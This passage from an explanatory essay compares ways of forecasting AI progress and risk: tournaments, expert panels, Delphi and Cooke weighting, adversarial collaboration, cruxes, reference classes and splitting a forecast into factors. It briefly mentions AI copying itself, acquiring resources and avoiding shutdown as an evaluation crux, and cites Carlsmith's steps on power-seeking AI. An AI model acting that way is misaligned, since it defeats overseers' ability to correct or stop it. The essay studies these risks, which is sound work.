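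Some participants blamed the format. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He complained that the discussion covered 59 questions instead of concentrating on a few central ones, and he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. Under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another participant doubted that anyone could settle such complex questions in written comment threads.

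About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The two groups in the tournament therefore differed in more than their knowledge of AI and their skill at forecasting.

In a public survey run alongside the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, but nobody has measured it. For very unlikely events, the wording of a question may therefore affect a forecast more than any evidence the forecaster has read.

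### How accurate the participants were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions. Three of these questions concern the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts).

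| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's actual score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's actual score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's actual score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Brier scores for that question are

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95
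domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84.

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One surprising question is weak evidence of a group's general accuracy, but both groups underestimated the outcomes on all four questions.

Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts were closer on AI but further off on climate technology, as one would expect if they were simply more inclined to believe in rapid technical progress. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

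Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

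The institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about the distant future, so the results so far give no reason to trust either group's forecast for 2100. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

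### A panel that answers every month

The tournament's forecasts stopped in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys its members every month for three years. According to a summary of its launch, the panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. This alone does not show who is right. The tournament's participants had underestimated AI progress, but the panel's members can revise their views as new models come out.

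About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Combining their forecasts helps with the disagreement but cannot add information that none of them has.

Survey forecasts are easy to misreport. The institute first reported that the panel's average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* report (2025), pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose it would give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will, though the two expect very different futures. The institute corrected the wording, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

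### Structured elicitation

Structured elicitation means collecting and combining experts' estimates by fixed rules. RAND developed the best-known version, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. A coordinator asks experts for estimates separately, sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and the reasons for them, and then asks again. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to sway the others. In an early exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. Their highest first estimate was 100 times the lowest, but after several rounds the highest was about twice the lowest.

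Agreement of this kind does not prove that a forecast is accurate. Better evidence comes from a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, in which Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in 12 of 16 studies.

Researchers in Australia developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) for group estimates. Each person studies the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. The group then compares answers, shares evidence and clarifies words that people have understood differently. Everyone makes a second private estimate, and the coordinator averages these rather than asking the group to agree. In the IARPA tournaments, discussion generally made estimates on geopolitical questions more accurate.

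Group members can bring in outside evidence during the discussion. If the group is forecasting demand for radiologists, for example, one member might know that radiologists spend only about a third of the day reading images. But members can share only what they already know, so the coordinator has to invite people from the relevant fields.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten questions whose answers the coordinator knows. For each question, they give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the truth. All ten of Anna's ranges contain the truth, which is above her middle estimate five times and below it five times. Four of Ben's ranges contain the truth, which is above his middle estimate twice and below it twice. For the other six questions, the truth is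 above his range three times and below it three times.

Cooke's method asks how often a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance. For Anna the answer is about 55% of the time, and for Ben about 0.2%. Ben's ranges are narrower, so suppose that he gets twice her score for being informative. Their weights are

Anna: 0.55 × 1 = 0.55
Ben: 0.0018 × 2 = 0.0036,

which gives Anna more than 99% of the total. Cooke and Abigail Colson tested the method on 33 studies by setting the weights with some of the test questions and scoring the result on the others. In most of the studies, it did better than giving all the experts equal weight.

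Test questions are hard to choose for AI forecasts. The institute would have given the experts more weight if it had used the tournament's AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters more weight if it had used climate technology. Neither choice has much support for a forecast about 2100, because short-run accuracy was not associated with any particular view of long-term risk.

There is good evidence from other subjects that how people combine forecasts matters. The Good Judgment Project won the IARPA competition after randomly assigning its forecasters to different kinds of training and teamwork. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the project's best method of combining forecasts did 60% better than a simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone. Some of that gain came from better forecasters and training rather than from how the forecasts were combined.

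### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, after the tournament had failed to bring the two sides together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

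At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said that something other than the other side's arguments had changed their minds.

Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says he has seen no evidence that they would have agreed after 1,000 hours.

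The project was better at showing what the two groups disagreed about. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. They also gave similar probabilities that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

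A forecasting team could use this to decide which outside evidence to look for. Historians, economists and political scientists study how long very capable AI takes to transform a society and how well governments respond to a new danger, and another benchmark score would not settle either question.

The study had only 22 participants, and the worried ones were recruited through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Another group of worried experts might have had different reasons for their concern. Participants also said that seeing their own peers change their minds would be among the findings most likely to change theirs, which suggests that the 11 forecasts in each group were not fully independent.

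### Asking which finding would change a forecast

Participants in the same project also had to name cruxes, which are questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their estimate of the risk. A forecaster who names a crux makes a conditional forecast for each possible answer. As in the biosecurity survey, the average of these forecasts, weighted by the probability of each answer, must equal the current forecast.

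One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger says that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. If nobody has found such abilities by then, which the sceptics thought about 99% likely, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09%.

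A crux can be expected to narrow a disagreement only if the two sides also disagree about how likely the finding in question is. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 25%, and would raise it to 35% if the finding appeared and lower it to 20% if it did not. If she gives the finding a one-in-three chance, she expects her estimate to stay at 25% on average. A sceptic who gives it a 1% chance expects her estimate to fall to about 20%.

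The institute calculated that one of the best cruxes should close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The tournament's short-run questions had been even less useful. Morris says experts and superforecasters often gave the same answers to them, so the results could not show which side was right about the distant future.

Conditional forecasts can also show which evidence would do little to resolve a disagreement. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters' under that assumption, so better estimates of the brain's computing power could do little to close the gap.

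Forecasters do not always revise their forecasts as they said they would. For example, the biosecurity forecasts did not clearly rise after AI matched the virologists. Writing down the planned revision beforehand at least makes it obvious when someone has not made it.

Morris would like forecasters to make their predictions conditional on policies also, since a government needs to know how its actions affect the risk. These forecasts are easy to misread as estimates of a policy's effect. If governments pass strict AI laws mainly after serious accidents, the risk of another accident may be higher in the futures with strict laws, even though the laws reduce it. The question for the forecaster has to be how passing the law would change the risk, with everything else the same.

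### Recording forecasts before an experiment reports

Once people know the result of an experiment, they easily convince themselves that they expected it. Researchers can prevent this by collecting forecasts first. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked academics to predict how 15 kinds of payment and encouragement would affect people's effort at a task. The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. An expert's field, academic rank, number of citations and experience of similar experiments did not predict accuracy.

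Experts from other fields did no worse, which is encouraging for a team that wants to bring in outsiders. But all of those experts were academics and the task was simple, so the result may not transfer to forecasts about AI.

The laboratory trial with novices and METR's first trial with programmers both collected forecasts in advance, and in both, experts expected too much of AI. Averaging forecasts cancels errors when some are too high and others too low. But in METR's study, the economists and the machine-learning experts both expected AI, on average, to reduce the time needed by nearly 40%, so combining the two groups would not have corrected the error.

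A team can get more from this method by also recording how much it will change its main forecast after each possible result. Otherwise it may see a surprising result and leave the forecast unchanged. The method's main weakness is that it requires an experiment, and no experiment run today can directly test a forecast about 2050.

### Reference classes from the history of technology

A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the one being forecast. The forecaster starts with how often the event happened in those cases, then adjusts for what is different this time. A team forecasting how fast companies will adopt AI could start with how fast companies adopted electric motors or personal computers.

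Experts often find it hard to improve on such a starting point. *Long range subjective probability* cites Philip Tetlock's earlier research on political forecasting, in which specialists struggled to beat people from other fields. They also struggled to beat simple extrapolation from past rates when predicting economic figures and changes of leader or policy. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed when the past record was clear. For example, they gave similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency.

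Forecasters disagreed about events with no obvious precedent because they could choose among several reference classes. McCluskey recalls that in 2022 many superforecasters saw AI as the latest in a long series of overhyped technologies. In the adversarial collaboration, the two sides started from different historical patterns, both real, and reached very different estimates. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents.

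A team can reduce this problem by using more than one class and stating the weights. Suppose it wants the probability that most large banks will adopt a new tool within a few years. If 20% of comparable changes to basic equipment spread that fast, and 60% of comparable office programs did, a team that finds both classes equally relevant would start at

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%.

These figures are invented. The calculation still depends on a judgement about relevance, but it makes that judgement visible, so a historian or an economist can dispute it.

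### Giving each factor to the field that studies it

A team can also split a forecast into factors and ask a different field about each. Suppose it wants the probability that, by the end of 2030, most large banks will be using AI to cut the time they spend updating old software by at least a fifth. Three things have to happen:

| Factor | Probability | Who studies it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI can do such work on a demanding benchmark | 0.8 | Machine-learning researchers |
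| Gain at work: given that capability, bank programmers who use AI save at least a fifth of their time | 0.5 | Researchers who run field experiments |
| Adoption: given both, most large banks use it | 0.4 | Economists and historians of technology |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the team can multiply them:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16.

Now suppose that a field experiment finds smaller savings than the team expected, and it lowers the second factor to 0.2. The forecast becomes

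0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.064.

Using 0.2 assumes that the finding transfers to banks in 2030. If the team gives that only an even chance, it could use 0.35, the midpoint of 0.2 and 0.5, and the forecast would be 0.112.

The same layout shows where outside evidence would help most. The team writes down a plausible range for each factor and recalculates the forecast at both ends:

| Factor | Plausible range | Resulting forecast |
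|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Gain at work | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.064 to 0.256 |
| Adoption | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.12 to 0.20 |

The gain at work matters most because its range is the widest in proportion to its value. If a field experiment were equally likely to move that factor to 0.2 or 0.8, the forecast would move from 0.16 to either 0.064 or 0.256. The change is 0.096 either way, so the team's expected Brier score would improve by 0.096², or about 0.009. A new benchmark that moved capability to 0.7 or 0.9 would change the forecast by only 0.02 and improve the expected score by 0.0004. The experiment's expected improvement is about 23 times as large, but a team made up entirely of machine learning researchers might well choose the benchmark.

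Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's computing power, also used this method for the risk from AI that seeks power. Hadshar lists his first four steps:

- Such AI becomes possible and affordable to build (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build and use it (80%).
- It is much harder to build a version that does not seek power in unintended ways than one that does but still looks attractive (40%).
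- Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, perhaps more than a trillion dollars' worth (65%).

The probabilities of the steps multiply to about 14%. A reader who disagrees can say which step is wrong and which field might have better evidence on it. Economists, for example, can help assess the incentives, and safety engineers can help assess how organisations let damage spread.

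Leaving out a factor can make a product like this much too high. If banking regulators must approve the software, and there is a 50% chance that they will by 2030, the 0.16 in the bank example should be 0.08 (unless the adoption figure already allows for approval). Hinton's forecast about radiologists left out several factors of this kind. Leaving out another route to the same outcome makes the estimate too low. Banks might save the same amount of time by replacing their old software altogether. If the question counts that, the team has to add the probability that it happens and the first route does not.

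Dependence between factors causes a less visible error. Suppose each field gives its probability without assuming that the other steps have happened, and that two futures are equally likely. In one, AI turns out to be reliable, and the three probabilities are 1, 0.8 and 0.7. In the other it does not, and they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, exactly the numbers in the example. But the correct answer is

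0.5 × (1 × 0.8 × 0.7) + 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.29,

nearly twice the 0.16 that comes from multiplying the averages. The steps tend to succeed together, so a team must ask the economist how likely adoption is if the tool works well, not how likely it is in general.

Splitting a forecast into steps can make it too low or too high. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance of winning was about 2%. Trump won, and a candidate who has survived four such stages is more likely than before to survive the fifth. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the error of overlooking this the multiple-stage fallacy. Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration worried, conversely, that people trust long arguments about the future too much. The team should therefore also estimate the overall probability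 directly and investigate any large difference between the two results.

Dividing a forecast into separate factors does not guarantee that forecasters will study each one well. Cotra's biological anchors model has a separate factor for algorithmic progress, but she studied it little and assigned it a single rate. As far as the published record shows, nobody has tested whether splitting AI forecasts by field makes them more accurate.

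### A procedure for a forecasting team

A small team could combine these methods as follows. The last column gives the evidence from AI questions, which is much more limited than the evidence from geopolitics or psychology.

| Step | Tested on AI questions? |
|---|---|
| 1. Write a question with a date and a clear way to decide the answer. Have someone outside the team say what they think it means. | Partly. The panel's "rapid progress" question shows what a bad wording does. |
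| 2. Extend the current trend and find at least two reference classes. | Partly. The trend rule beat individuals over the tournament's 38 questions, only some of which were about AI. |
| 3. Split the forecast into conditional factors and find someone who studies each one. | Used by Carlsmith and Cotra, but not tested for accuracy. |
| 4. Collect private estimates with ranges, discuss them, collect them again and take the median. | Partly. The median helped in the tournament. Discussion did not bring people together on AI risk, and its effect on accuracy there is unknown. |
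| 5. Find the factor whose uncertainty matters most, and look for outside evidence on it. | No. The institute has measured the value of possible findings, but most of its questions resolve in 2030. |
| 6. Before a relevant study reports, record the expected result and how each outcome would change the forecast. | Partly. Two trials collected forecasts in advance. Nobody has shown that planning the change improves later forecasts. |
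| 7. When the study reports, estimate q, the probability that the finding transfers, and update. | No. |
| 8. Score the forecast and keep the record. | Yes, for short-run questions. |

A team with only an afternoon should probably do steps 1 and 2 and the private estimates in step 4, because these are quick and have the most evidence behind them. Step 3 is worth adding when everyone on the team comes from the same field, because if nobody can estimate a factor, the team probably needs to ask someone outside it who can.
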